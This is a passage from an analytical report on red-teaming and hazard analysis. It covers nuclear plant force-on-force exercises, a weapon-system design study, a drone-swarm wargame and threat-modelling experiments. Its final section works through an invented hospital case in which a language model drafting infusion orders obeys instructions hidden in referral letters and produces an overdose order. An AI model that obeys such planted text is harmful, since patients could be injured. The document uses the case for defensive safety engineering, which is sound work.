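Plants did much worse in the 1990s. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of those 57, guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman, who recounts this, agrees that security has improved significantly since. The improvement is probably real, because the NRC later assumed a larger attacking force. But the format of the exercises also changed, so comparing the two failure rates doesn't measure the improvement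 precisely.

### How a failure becomes a corrective action

When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant may need a temporary measure while it works out a permanent repair. Suppose the attackers in the invented example reached both pumps because a parked lorry blocked the guards' route. The plant could post another guard near the pumps that day, then ban parking on the route, change the defence plan and train the guards on it.

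The regulations require plants to put such failures into their *corrective action programme*, the system they use to track and correct problems and prevent them from recurring. NRC inspectors check that the plant has recorded the weakness. Each finding therefore has a written history and someone responsible for it, which many red-team exercises lack. The exercises can also improve how guards fight. The NRC reports that its observations led to advice on how guards should identify targets and move so that they are less likely to shoot each other.

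The retest is a weaker part of the cycle because the next NRC exercise may be three years away and may use a different target set. Plant operators can find out sooner whether a repair works by repeating the original attack in one of their own annual exercises.

Under the system in use in 2025, an ineffective exercise also led to a formal finding. All eight failures since 2018 were rated Green, the NRC's lowest rating, for very low security significance, even though the simulated attacks destroyed everything needed to cause a meltdown. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, explains that the rating process treated an ineffective exercise as a Green finding. The colour therefore doesn't distinguish a narrow defeat from a complete collapse, or show that a real attack would have done little harm.

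### Who should write and run the test?

Three safeguards have helped keep the plants from influencing the NRC's exercises. The mock attackers have been independent of the plant under test, the NRC has supplied standardised laser equipment, and its inspectors have written the scenarios. None of these applies when the NRC observes an exercise that a plant runs itself.

Even the NRC's own exercises aren't fully independent of the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one of the two mock attack forces, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. Inspectors and special-operations advisers oversee both, but the managers belong to an industry that benefits when the guards win.

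The dispute goes back to the 1990s. According to Lyman, the industry responded to its poor results by pressing the NRC to end the tests, which it did in 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led them, objected internally, and the NRC restored the programme after the press reported the conflict. The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself, with the NRC as an observer. Orrik objected again, calling this a "rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC was still on course to accept the proposal when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. A 2005 law required evaluations at least every three years.

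The number of exercises the NRC runs per inspection cycle has since fallen from three to two in 2014 and to one in January 2026. In March 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked that plants write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval. In July, two months after the president ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens, the institute asked for an end to NRC-led exercises.

The NRC's staff instead recommended two NRC-run exercises in each inspection, because a single exercise might end quickly, involve few guards or test only one line of attack. They also reported that, despite many earlier inspections, exercises still revealed weaknesses that were hard to see in a plant's security plans. The staff were willing to let plants write scenarios, but the NRC would choose the target sets and lines of attack and approve the finished scenarios.

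The commissioners went further than their staff. In *Staff Requirements*, Safford (2026) records their decision to keep one NRC-run exercise per inspection during the 2026 to 2028 cycle and have the NRC inspect a plant-run exercise as well. After that cycle, the NRC will only observe a single plant-run exercise. Lyman points out that the staff hadn't offered this option.

In comments to Nuclear News, Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the change. He said plant staff know their buildings better than inspectors do, so they can make scenarios more realistic, and the NRC will still choose the target. Groom also welcomed the decision to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, because he thought the labels encouraged both sides to focus on winning. King similarly argues that the labels led to disputes over the scenarios, and that pauses and simulated effects can distort a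 result.

Plant staff could use their local knowledge to improve a scenario without controlling the whole test. A maintenance worker, for example, may know that a door often sticks open, which inspectors could miss in a week. Letting the plant write the scenarios would also save the NRC fairly little time. King estimates that an inspection with two exercises would take 208 hours of inspectors' time if the NRC wrote the scenarios and 144 if the plant did, a difference of 64 hours every three years.

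Lyman's main objection is that a plant that runs its own test has many opportunities to favour its guards. Even without cheating, its managers could choose a familiar route for the attackers or a night when their best team is on duty. If the NRC still chooses the target, that prevents only some of this. The commissioners' decision doesn't specify who will choose the target after 2028 or supply the attackers, and the staff have until June 2028 to produce a plan.

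Lyman also calls the reform "legally dubious", but this objection is weaker than the practical one. The law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, but the provision that King quotes doesn't explicitly require the NRC to run the exercises itself. Under the same provision, the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest as it considers necessary, which gives the commissioners considerable discretion.

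Plants achieved the low failure rate while an outside body was testing them, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Supporters of the reform can still cite it as evidence that plants need less supervision. The 2026 to 2028 cycle offers a better comparison, because each plant should have one exercise run by the NRC and another that it runs itself. The NRC could compare how much of the target set the attackers destroy in each. If they destroy more in the NRC's exercises, that would be a reason to keep those exercises.

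Ending the labels could make this comparison harder. King expects the NRC to stop formally judging outcomes, so the report to Congress would no longer include a yearly count of ineffective exercises. The commissioners promised to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but the NRC will need another consistent measure to do so. It could drop the Green findings and still record which parts of the target set survived.

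The exercises may also become easier regardless of who runs them. The staff planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that limits how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can combine. They also planned to stop physically testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and to use other inspections to look for weaknesses against those tactics. The limit can prevent absurd scenarios, but real attackers don't have to follow it, and they could still succeed with a tactic that is hard to simulate.

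A separate proposal would change what counts as a failure, which is step 1 of the six-step cycle. According to Lyman, the NRC has proposed that a deliberately caused meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident would not count as radiological sabotage if projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. If plants then based their target sets on radiation doses instead of core damage, attackers might have to destroy more equipment to succeed, so the same guards could pass more exercises without defending the plant any better.

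### What carries over to other systems

Other industries could choose a red team's target in the same way. The owner of a lift with door contacts and a separate relay that cuts the motor's power could treat them as a target set, so the red team would succeed only if it defeated both. If the lift's log failed halfway through the night, the owner should use the indeterminate category instead of recording a success for the caretaker.

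Target sets are harder to list for systems whose failures engineers understand less well. Nuclear engineers know what makes fuel overheat, and the pumps and pipes stay in the same place for years. For the reconnaissance drone, an important loss was commanders acting on wrong information, and whether that happens depends on the mission and on what the commanders already believe. Software can also change every week, so analysts would have to keep revising the list under the rule about changes to equipment.

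A fixed adversary is most useful when attackers' abilities change slowly. A regulator can define an armed group and expect the definition to remain reasonable for some years, but a new hacking tool can spread around the world in days. The NRC inspects plants' computer defences separately, and those inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects fewer cybersecurity findings as the plants' relatively new programmes mature, and it is moving the inspections from every two years to every three.

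The NRC's secrecy is also harder to reproduce elsewhere. According to its list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, the NRC restricts access to its guide to target sets. It also withholds the details of serious security findings. This makes sense because a plant's target sets would tell an attacker what to destroy. But outsiders can't check whether a scenario was demanding, so they have to trust whoever wrote and judged it. The NRC at least has a legal duty to limit conflicts of interest and report to Congress. A company that tests its own product in secret and announces only that it passed gives outsiders much less reason to believe the result.

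## Do red teams guided by hazard analysis find what the analysts missed?

Mock attacks on nuclear plants are a poor way to find targets that engineers overlooked. Two American research projects gave red teams more freedom to look for gaps. In one, security specialists reviewed the design of an imaginary weapon system. In the other, a red team planned attacks on an AI-run drone swarm without seeing how the defenders had designed it. Both red teams raised points that the other side had missed, but neither attacked a working system.

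### Silverfish: one design and three teams

The Cyber Security Requirements Methodology is a procedure for setting security requirements while a system is still a preliminary design. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues developed it and tried it once, in a nine-month project for the US Department of Defense (*Cyber Security Requirements Methodology*, 2018).

The test case was Silverfish, a hypothetical weapon system that keeps people and vehicles out of a field of about 100 acres. One operator, parked about 150 metres away, controls 50 ground weapons by radio. Sensors and a small drone show the operator who is approaching. The weapons might fire at somebody who has wandered in, or fail to fire at an enemy. A vehicle can cross the field in about three minutes, so a delay can be as bad as a failure.

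In this method, a blue team of people who know how soldiers use such weapons judges the consequences of an attack. A red team of security specialists judges how likely attacks are and which defences would help. A team of systems engineers maintains the design and tries to reconcile the other two teams' judgements. In the trial, the blue team came from an Army weapons research centre, the red team from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and Virginia Commonwealth University, and the engineers from the University of Virginia.

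| Step | Team | Result for Silverfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | Engineers | A basic design, after three months of discussions with the blue team |
| 2. Rank the consequences | Blue | 11 unwanted outcomes in four priority groups, after a five-hour meeting |
| 3. Propose resilience features | Engineers | Backups and monitoring for weapon control, communications and sensors |
| 4. Judge attacks and solutions | Red | Eight conclusions about the design |
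| 5. Revise the design | Engineers | New diagrams and a compromise on weapon control |
| 6. Rank again | Blue | A response to the red team's conclusions and the compromise |

The blue team put four outcomes in the top group: wrongful firing through manipulated commands, delayed firing, delayed deployment and deactivated weapons. It put late or false sensor information in the second group, and delays in messages to and from higher command in the last.

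*Resilience* here means that the system can detect an attack and keep working safely. The engineers proposed a well-protected monitor, called a Sentinel, that compares the operator's order with the command about to reach the weapon. If the two differ, the Sentinel blocks the shot and takes the main control program out of service. The operator can then test a backup and switch to it. Different developers build the backup, so malicious code hidden in one program is unlikely to be in the other.

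The engineers also built a prototype from small, cheap computers, and it showed that the Sentinel delays firing because it has to hold each command while checking it. This safeguard against one outcome in the top group therefore makes another outcome in the same group more likely.

### What the red team changed

The engineers withheld the blue team's ranking from the red team because they wanted a technical judgement. The hazard analysis therefore guided this red team only indirectly, by helping to shape the design.

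The red team's most important advice was to keep the hardware and software that fire the weapons apart from the more complicated sensor software, give each its own display, and have strong developers write the weapon-control software and test it from end to end. If all this were done, the red team thought, weapon control would be so difficult to attack that backups should go first to communications, then to the sensors, and last to weapon control.

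The blue team had put wrongful firing in its top group because it was ranking consequences, while the red team was arguing that good software would make this consequence unlikely. Both teams can be right, provided that the separation and the careful programming work as intended. If they don't, Silverfish has no other safeguard against its worst outcome.

The engineers considered the difference critical and came up with an unplanned compromise. If managers dropped the backup, the weapon-control system should still detect an attack and prevent its immediate effects. Commanders would then decide how to carry on without it. The blue team replied that resilient sensors would be worth having even then, because they would help keep the operator safe and let commanders respond by other means.

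The blue team also accepted the separation. It was optimistic that operators could manage two displays, although the prototype had suggested that switching between them during a simultaneous physical and cyber attack could be confusing. It also agreed to a voice-only link with higher command, which would remove a digital route into the system.

The red team mainly changed the order of priorities, and not all of its eight conclusions were new. It endorsed encryption, which the blue team had already asked for in step 1. The engineers' drawings from step 3 already included the option of separating weapon control from the sensor displays. The red team recommended making this separation a requirement and argued that it reduced the need for a backup.

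One conclusion did identify a situation missing from the blue team's list. If two protected fields lay close together and their operators had to work across both, the system might need to check who was giving the orders. Before accepting this requirement, the blue team wanted to find out how common such deployments would be. That was reasonable, but it left the most original finding unresolved.

Horowitz and colleagues also did no cost analysis in the trial, so managers never made a final decision about the design. Silverfish existed only as diagrams and a prototype, and the red team didn't try to break into the prototype. The team relied mainly on experience, supported by a search of databases of past attacks and known weaknesses.

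A journal account of the trial, *A Preliminary Design-Phase Security Methodology for Cyber–Physical Systems* (2019), makes the outcome sound tidier. It reports that the blue team agreed with the red team, and its final recommendations include resilience for weapon control, communications and sensors. It doesn't mention the engineers' compromise.

The same article nearly provides a comparison case without a red team. The University of Virginia researchers analysed Silverfish again with STPA and a computer simulation, using the blue team's ranking but holding no red-team meeting. They identified seven possible resilience features and gave four high priority: protecting the system's settings, a redundant way to send commands, two-factor authorisation of commands, and backup communications.

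The researchers conclude that the red team and the simulation-based analysis agree, and that the simulation-based analysis needs much less labour. The two do agree on backup communications, but the simulation-based analysis gave high priority to redundancy in sending commands, while the red team had ranked a backup for weapon control last. The red team could also recommend better software instead of a backup, whereas the simulation-based analysis looked only at resilience features. The evidence that the red team contributed another kind of solution is therefore clearer than the evidence that it contributed new attacks. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the group that led the red-team work also produced the simulation-based analysis and started from some of the same material.

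By November 2019, the developers had turned the six steps into a loop, so that engineers could repeat them until the design was adequate. Beling, Sherburne and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber Security Requirements Methodology*, also propose a measure of whether it is:

recovery ratio = measured recovery time / expected recovery time.

A design is unacceptable if the ratio of its recovery time to the time allowed is above one. In an invented example, the designers allow 60 seconds to recover from an attack on the radio link. In a simulation, the system takes 20 seconds to detect the attack, 15 to isolate it and 40 to switch to the backup, including the operator's decision. The ratio is 75/60 = 1.25, so the design fails. With a measure like this, the Silverfish teams would have had something to test instead of relying on their judgement. Beling and colleagues list further case studies, on Silverfish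 and on drones, only as future work.

### Both sides use the same method

The drone-swarm wargame tested more directly whether attackers can use hazard analysis. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, all of the SEI, presented it in March 2026 in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*.

The swarm guards the perimeter of a military base. One person supervises it through an AI agent that turns their instructions into missions. A computer-vision model looks for intruders. The defenders used STPA-Sec to work backward from losses to the attacks that could cause them, and preferred safeguards that would help against several attacks.

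The red team had only black-box knowledge: what the swarm was for, but not how the defenders had built it. It couldn't draw the real control structure, so it used a modified version of STPA-Sec and worked out what any such swarm must do: plan the mission, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable on its route, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. The defenders' design did contain all five functions.

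A stranger could do the same with a lift. Without seeing any drawings, they would know that it needs something to move the car, something to work the doors, and something to keep the car still while the doors are open. They could then plan an attack on the last of these and list what else they needed to find out.

This is encouraging for outside testers, who often can't see how a product works. But surveillance drones are familiar, and testers would find it harder to guess the functions of a system unlike any they had seen.

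Both sides named the same four losses, but in a different order:

| Loss | Defenders' order | Red team's order |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 1 | 3 |
| Equipment or property | 2 | 4 |
| The mission of defending the base | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitive information | 4 | 1 |

The defenders have good reason to put lives first, whatever an attacker wants. But if they spend their security budget in the same order, they will protect sensitive information last, even though the red team ranked it first. The red team's ranking is useful for predicting where attacks will come, but it doesn't measure how much each loss matters.

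The two lists of hazards also largely matched. Both included drones that fly too close to aircraft or the ground, send incorrect reports, leak information or fall into an enemy's hands. The red team also listed loss of control of a drone, which the defenders had missed.

That omission is serious, but the defenders could have found it without taking an attacker's point of view, because Carter and colleagues had already listed an out-of-control drone among the three hazards in their earlier published analysis of a reconnaissance mission. The omission may also matter less than it seems, since an uncontrollable drone usually does harm by hitting something, and the defenders had already listed collisions. However, their safeguards against collisions might not work if the drone no longer responds to commands.

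### Three attacks on the same alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in more detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which the swarm gives no alert even though an unidentified person is present.

In the first attack, intruders disguised themselves as friendly troops. The red team expected the swarm to ignore the intruders because it guards a friendly base and shouldn't raise an alarm about its own side. The attack failed because the defenders' system recognises friendly troops by special visual tags, and a uniform alone isn't enough. A real enemy might next try to obtain or copy a tag, so the result applies only to this attack against this safeguard.

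In the second attack, intruders wear a printed pattern designed to make the vision model overlook them. The defenders had considered training the model on such patterns and processing its input to weaken their effect. The two sides could not settle by discussion whether this would work, so the recorded outcome is that the attack needs practical red-teaming. This is useful because the defenders now know which experiment to fund.

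The third attack succeeded. The drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous, so the red team proposed decoys that would draw a drone off its route while intruders came in elsewhere. The defenders had no safeguard against this. No component fails in this attack, and the drone does what its designers wanted. A team that tested only the vision model would probably miss this attack, because the model could correctly report every decoy as ambiguous.

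### What the 21 attacks can show

The red team proposed 21 attacks. Walsh and colleagues judged 20 relevant to the defenders' system. The defenders hadn't anticipated 11. Of the 21 attacks, three succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

The published totals don't show whether the unanticipated attacks were the ones that succeeded, which is the most important comparison. All ten attacks that succeeded at least in part could have been among the 11 the defenders hadn't anticipated, which would be strong evidence that anticipating an attack helps to stop it. The totals also allow for none of the ten to have been among those 11, in which case the defenders' foresight would have done them little good. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and develop safeguards, but the totals are consistent with either case.

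The presentation doesn't explain who judged the outcomes or what counted as partial success. The unresolved attack with the printed pattern suggests that the two sides debated most outcomes instead of testing them, so the results depend on the judges' assumptions. The published list also includes only 20 of the 21 attacks.

Percentages of attacks are a poor measure because they depend on how the red team divides its ideas into separate attacks. The list has one entry for diverting a drone with ambiguous signals and another for making two drones investigate at once. A different team might have counted these as one attack. Three successful attacks matter more to the people defending the base than 11 failures, since intruders need only one that works.

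The list better supports another of the conclusions, that STPA-Sec directs a red team towards the whole system. By a rough count, only five or six of the 20 named attacks aim at an AI model. The others involve things like sensors, batteries, radio links, bad weather and an operator overwhelmed by alerts. This is much broader than the published AI red-teaming that Sinha and colleagues reviewed. But nobody gave the same task to a red team without STPA-Sec, and people who know drones well might have thought of batteries and bad weather anyway.

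### Would any second team have found as much?

A defender's list of hazards is never complete, so almost any second team would add to it. We can't credit a red team's extra findings to hazard analysis or the adversary's point of view without knowing how much an ordinary second team would have added. Controlled experiments on analysis methods help a little in estimating that amount, but none of them tests a red team.

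The best-known experiment with STPA covers only accidents. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider how each component could fail. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used each method once, on a different system: a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. They measured the software safety requirements each method produced, the variety of those requirements and the time taken.

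| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA found the most requirements and took the longest. It found slightly more per minute than FMEA, because its share of the requirements was about 36% larger and it took only 23% longer.

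The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's count by the total that all three methods reported, and the three shares add up to exactly 100%. So either no two methods ever found the same requirement, or the total counts shared requirements more than once. Either way, the shares measure how long the lists were. The study had no expert list showing which requirements were correct or which ones all three methods had missed. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so there are only nine lists to compare, three for each method.

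A larger SEI study of deliberate attacks did use experts as a benchmark. In *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, Mead (2018) reports on more than 250 people, from novices to professionals, who worked in teams to model threats to an aircraft maintenance program and a drone. They used three methods. STRIDE, from Microsoft, is a checklist of six kinds of threat, such as tampering and denial of service. Security Cards are a deck of prompts for brainstorming. In Persona non Grata, a team invents an attacker with a motive and skills and works out what that person would do.

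Teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but their results varied greatly from team to team, as did those of teams using STRIDE. Persona non Grata produced the narrowest and most consistent results. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, and teams using some methods never found certain types.

The SEI then combined elements of all three into a hybrid method and tried it on a real, medium-sized project. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports that this case study did not support general conclusions and that no single method is best.

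Other experiments have found small or uncertain differences between methods. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes an experiment comparing two variants of STRIDE, one that examines each element of a system and one that examines each interaction. Teams using the two variants didn't differ significantly in how many threats they found per hour, how many of those were correct or how many they overlooked. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated such a comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* because the earlier results had been inconclusive. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that teams using the interaction variant did better in a replication. It also describes a comparison of attack trees with *misuse cases*, which are short accounts of how somebody might abuse a system. Attack trees produced more threats,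 but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The number of attack scenarios found can vary more between people than between methods. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) tested a new kind of system diagram for internet-connected devices. Participants who used it found 69 attack scenarios on average, against 45 with an ordinary diagram. But the counts ranged from 2 to 182 with the new diagram and from 2 to 74 with the ordinary one. Some of the participants with the lowest counts had mostly modelled the example from the introductory video.

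Mead's result gives a rough idea of what an ordinary second team might have added in the wargame. Suppose a first team finds each valid threat with probability p, and a second team works independently. On average, the share of the second team's list that is new to the first team is

1 − p.

If p is a little under one half, as Mead's study suggests for a typical team, slightly more than half of the second list will be new. In the wargame, the defenders hadn't anticipated 11 of the 21 attacks (52%). Two groups of ordinary analysts could have produced a similar figure without a red team.

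The comparison is only approximate. Some threats are so obvious that both teams will find them, which makes the real overlap larger and the new share smaller. The wargame players may also have been better than Mead's teams, which included many novices. Still, we can't conclude from the 52% that the red team's point of view or its use of STPA-Sec made the difference.

The same reasoning supports adding a second team of some kind. If each team has a 40% chance of finding a particular threat, the chance that at least one of three independent teams finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But adding teams doesn't help with threats that a method systematically hides, such as the types that some of Mead's teams never found. Both sides of the wargame used STPA-Sec, so they may have shared its blind spots.

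## How do red-team findings become safety requirements?

The drone swarm's defenders had no safeguard against decoys, so after the wargame they needed at least one new requirement. The drones are supposed to investigate anything ambiguous, so the requirement couldn't simply be "the drones shall ignore decoys". To write a useful requirement, an analyst has to trace the attack through the system to a hazard, then find out what should have stopped it.

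### An invented example: the planted referral letters

In a hypothetical hospital, a language model drafts orders for infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The model reads the referral letter and the patient's record, then proposes a drug and a rate. A pharmacist approves or corrects the draft. The pump rejects any rate above a fixed limit for that drug.

Anyone who can send the hospital a referral letter can get text to the assistant, so a red team plays an outsider who hides instructions in letters. The team works on a test copy of the system, with invented patients and pumps that empty into a beaker. It succeeds if a pump runs at a rate that would be unsafe for the patient named in the order.

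Twenty-four of the 200 planted letters alter the draft. The pharmacist catches 21 and approves three. The pump's fixed limit of 20 milligrams an hour stops two of the three, but the third order is for 15 milligrams an hour, so the pump accepts it.

The right rate for this drug is 0.1 milligrams an hour for each kilogram of body weight. The patient weighs 50 kilograms and should get 5 milligrams an hour, so the order is for three times the right dose. The hospital can't protect this patient by lowering the fixed limit, because a patient who weighs 130 kilograms needs 13 milligrams an hour and sometimes more.

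### Tracing the attack to a requirement

To trace a finding, the analyst starts with the red team's log and follows the links of an STPA analysis backwards from the attack to the hazard. The table shows this trace for the order that the pump accepted.

| Link | For the accepted order |
|---|---|
| Attack step | An outsider hides text in a referral letter telling the assistant to triple the rate |
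| Cause | The assistant obeys the text, the pharmacist misses the change, and the pump's limit ignores body weight |
| Unsafe control action | The pump controller starts the infusion at 15 milligrams an hour when the patient weighs 50 kilograms |
| Hazard | A pump delivers a drug at a rate that is unsafe for the patient connected to it |
| Safety constraint | A pump must not deliver a drug at a rate that is unsafe for the patient connected to it |
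| Safety requirement | None takes account of body weight, so the hospital needs a new one |

The assistant's draft and the pharmacist's approval were also unsafe control actions, and the analyst could have started from either. The pump is a better place to start because every order has to pass through it. A requirement on the pump would also protect the patient from a tired doctor who types 15 instead of 5.

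Tracing is quick only if someone recorded the links during the original analysis. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, even a system with five components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The paper's software stores each item with links to the others, and its example code requires every software component to have at least one safety responsibility. This requirement can catch a missing link but not a wrong one. In February 2026, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, issued guidance that recommends a similar trail from the threat model through the risk assessment to the tests.

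### What a finding changes

What the hospital has to change depends on where the trace leads.

| What the trace shows | What changes |
|---|---|
| The system violated an existing requirement | The design or the software, while the requirement normally stays the same |
| No requirement enforced the constraint | The list of requirements |
| The analysis relied on a false assumption | The assumption and every conclusion that depended on it |
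| The finding leads to no hazard | Nothing in the safety analysis, and the security team handles the finding |

A single exercise can produce all four results, as this one does. The hospital already required the assistant to take infusion rates only from its prescribing guide, and the 24 altered drafts violated that requirement. Engineers would normally repair the software without rewording the requirement. They should also find out why the assistant passed its earlier tests. If those tests used only genuine letters, they couldn't have revealed the problem, and the test plan needs to change too.

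The three approvals showed that the pharmacist was not the independent check the analysts had assumed. The pharmacist's screen showed each draft beside the assistant's own summary of the letter, and in these three cases the planted text had altered both. The hospital should show pharmacists the original letter and the prescribing guide instead of the summary. Correcting the false assumption can take more work than stopping the attack, because the hospital also has to reconsider every other scenario in which it relied on the pharmacist, including accidents such as the assistant misreading a blurred scan.

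The FDA describes another assumption that can fail in this way. A manufacturer may accept a software bug because it causes trouble only occasionally in normal use, but an attacker who learns how to trigger the bug could cause the same trouble continuously. The manufacturer then has to reconsider whether to accept the bug.

The order for 15 milligrams an hour exposed a missing requirement. The pump applied its fixed limit correctly, so it had no fault to repair.

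Finally, the red team noticed that an error message on the page for uploading letters names the hospital's software supplier. This might help an intruder, but it doesn't lead to any hazard on the hospital's list, so the security team can deal with it as routine work. Analysts should be careful about setting a finding aside like this, because the list may be incomplete. The drone swarm's defenders, for example, had left loss of control of a drone out of their list. If the page had revealed other patients' letters, the hospital would first have had to decide whether leaked records count as a loss.

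### Writing the new requirement

"The pump shall use safe limits for each patient" sounds sensible, but an inspector couldn't test it. The hospital could write this instead:

> Before starting an infusion of this drug, the pump controller shall reject any rate below 0.05 or above 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour, using a weight that ward staff measured and entered within the previous 24 hours.

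For the 50-kilogram patient, the controller would accept rates from 2.5 to 7.5 milligrams an hour and reject 15. The lower limit is there because a planted letter could also make the dose too low to work.

The requirement specifies where the weight comes from because, if the controller took it from the letter, the outsider could get around the limit by claiming that the patient weighs 150 kilograms. The controller would then accept 15 milligrams an hour. For the same reason, the hospital needs a second requirement: "The assistant shall have no means of changing recorded weights or pump limits."

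MITRE (2017), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, describes a weakness in two models of Hospira infusion pump that gave remote attackers full control without a password. They could change the pump's drug library, including its minimum and maximum limits.

Clinicians have to choose the range in the new requirement. A rate of 7.4 milligrams an hour would pass, although it is almost one and a half times the intended dose. If that much could injure a patient, the range is too wide. The requirement also doesn't cover an order for the wrong drug, which needs its own trace.

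### Why a vulnerability score does not measure safety severity

The hospital has to decide which finding to deal with first. Its security team may already rank weaknesses with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but Khlaaf objects to using CVSS for safety.

CVSS gives each weakness a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the system, publishes the version 4.0 specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness and how much damage this would do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and their data. It has no separate measure of injury, but a hospital can add one when it adjusts the score to its own circumstances. A supplier can also publish a safety rating, but this is optional and doesn't affect the score, and a weakness without a rating could still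 lead to injury.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides only the basic measures, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, so hospital staff who look up a published score may see a number that leaves out human safety. When a supplier gives no details of a weakness, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10. A score of 10 can therefore mean that a weakness is extremely serious or that nobody outside the company knows much about it. NVD warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

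Safety depends on how people use a product, and somebody who scores a weakness in a language model may not know whether a customer will use the model to draft infusion orders or birthday cards. The Hospira pumps' weakness scored 10 under an earlier version of CVSS, which seems right for a device that can give a fatal overdose. But an office computer that gave strangers the same control without a password could also score 10.

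*Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), written at MITRE under a contract with the FDA, was meant to make CVSS scores more useful to hospitals and device makers. Analysts answer a series of questions about a weakness, and the rubric flags any answer that suggests a patient could come to harm. The analyst may then need to do a separate hazard analysis. This division of work is sensible because it doesn't rely on the score to account for harm. The FDA has qualified the rubric for urgent disclosures about devices already on the market, provided that each score appears with the detailed ratings behind it.

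The rubric is also limited for safety work because, as in CVSS, analysts generally score each weakness in isolation, even when an attacker would exploit several in a row. In the hospital example, the overdose needed an assistant that obeyed the letter, a pharmacist who relied on the assistant's summary and a pump that did not account for body weight. An analyst who scored these one at a time could easily miss how dangerous they are together.

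To measure safety severity, the analyst should rate the loss at the end of the trace. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, from a centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, provides a scale for this:

| Level | Physical harm | Effect on the system's safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | Small reduction |
| Marginal | Major injuries | Margin effectively gone, but no actual harm |
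| Critical | Loss of life | Parts of the system break, but it can still recover |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | Total loss of the system |

A weakness belongs at a given CERT/CC safety level if it meets any one of that level's criteria, which include whether operators can cope. The CVSS safety rating distinguishes only between negligible harm and anything worse, so it rates a broken hip the same as a hundred deaths. CERT/CC's criterion for the safety margin is especially useful for red-team findings because an exercise normally stops before anyone gets hurt.

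The accepted order is rated critical on this scale if three times the right dose could kill the patient. The hospital must also consider how feasible the attack is. The FDA expects a weakness that a penetration tester has exploited to become easier for real attackers to exploit over the life of the device. A success rate of one in 200 letters offers little reassurance when each letter costs almost nothing to send.

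### When the model's weakness has no known fix

Language models often confuse data with instructions, and no known fix guarantees that the assistant will stop obeying text in letters. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that carefully written prompts can still defeat safety-trained models, and therefore recommends additional safeguards outside the model for regulated fields such as healthcare.

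A better model would help, but perhaps not enough. If a new model obeyed planted text in 1% of letters instead of 12%, and nothing else changed, the outsider would need about 2,400 letters for each expected success instead of 200. Staff might well notice that many strange letters, so the improvement is worth having. But an attacker could spread the letters over several years or improve their wording. With the weight limit, the pump refuses 15 milligrams an hour for a 50-kilogram patient no matter how many letters the attacker sends.

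"The assistant shall never obey text in a letter" is a testable requirement, but the assistant fails the test and nobody knows how to make it pass reliably. The hospital could set a weaker requirement, for example that planted text may alter no more than 2% of drafts in a standard test. This would leave fewer altered drafts for the pharmacist to catch. But the hospital would still have to rely on a part of the system that can enforce the safety constraint, such as the pump controller.

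The FDA similarly advises manufacturers to treat a known vulnerability they can't fully remove as a reasonably foreseeable risk and to consider further controls. For the hospital, this means assuming that an attacker could have written any of the assistant's drafts. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output from the action that follows it and propose controls at the moment of action. A wrong number in a draft hasn't harmed anybody yet, and the hospital can still refuse to act on it.

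The weight limit may not be the best available safeguard. The IET gives an order of preference for controlling risks: eliminate the risk, replace the process with a less hazardous one, add engineered safeguards and, last, rely on procedures. Telling pharmacists to be more careful would be the weakest option because it relies on procedure. The hospital could instead remove the infusion rate from the assistant's draft and have ordinary software calculate it from the measured weight and the prescribing guide. A planted letter could then no longer change the rate, although it might still lead the assistant to suggest the wrong drug.

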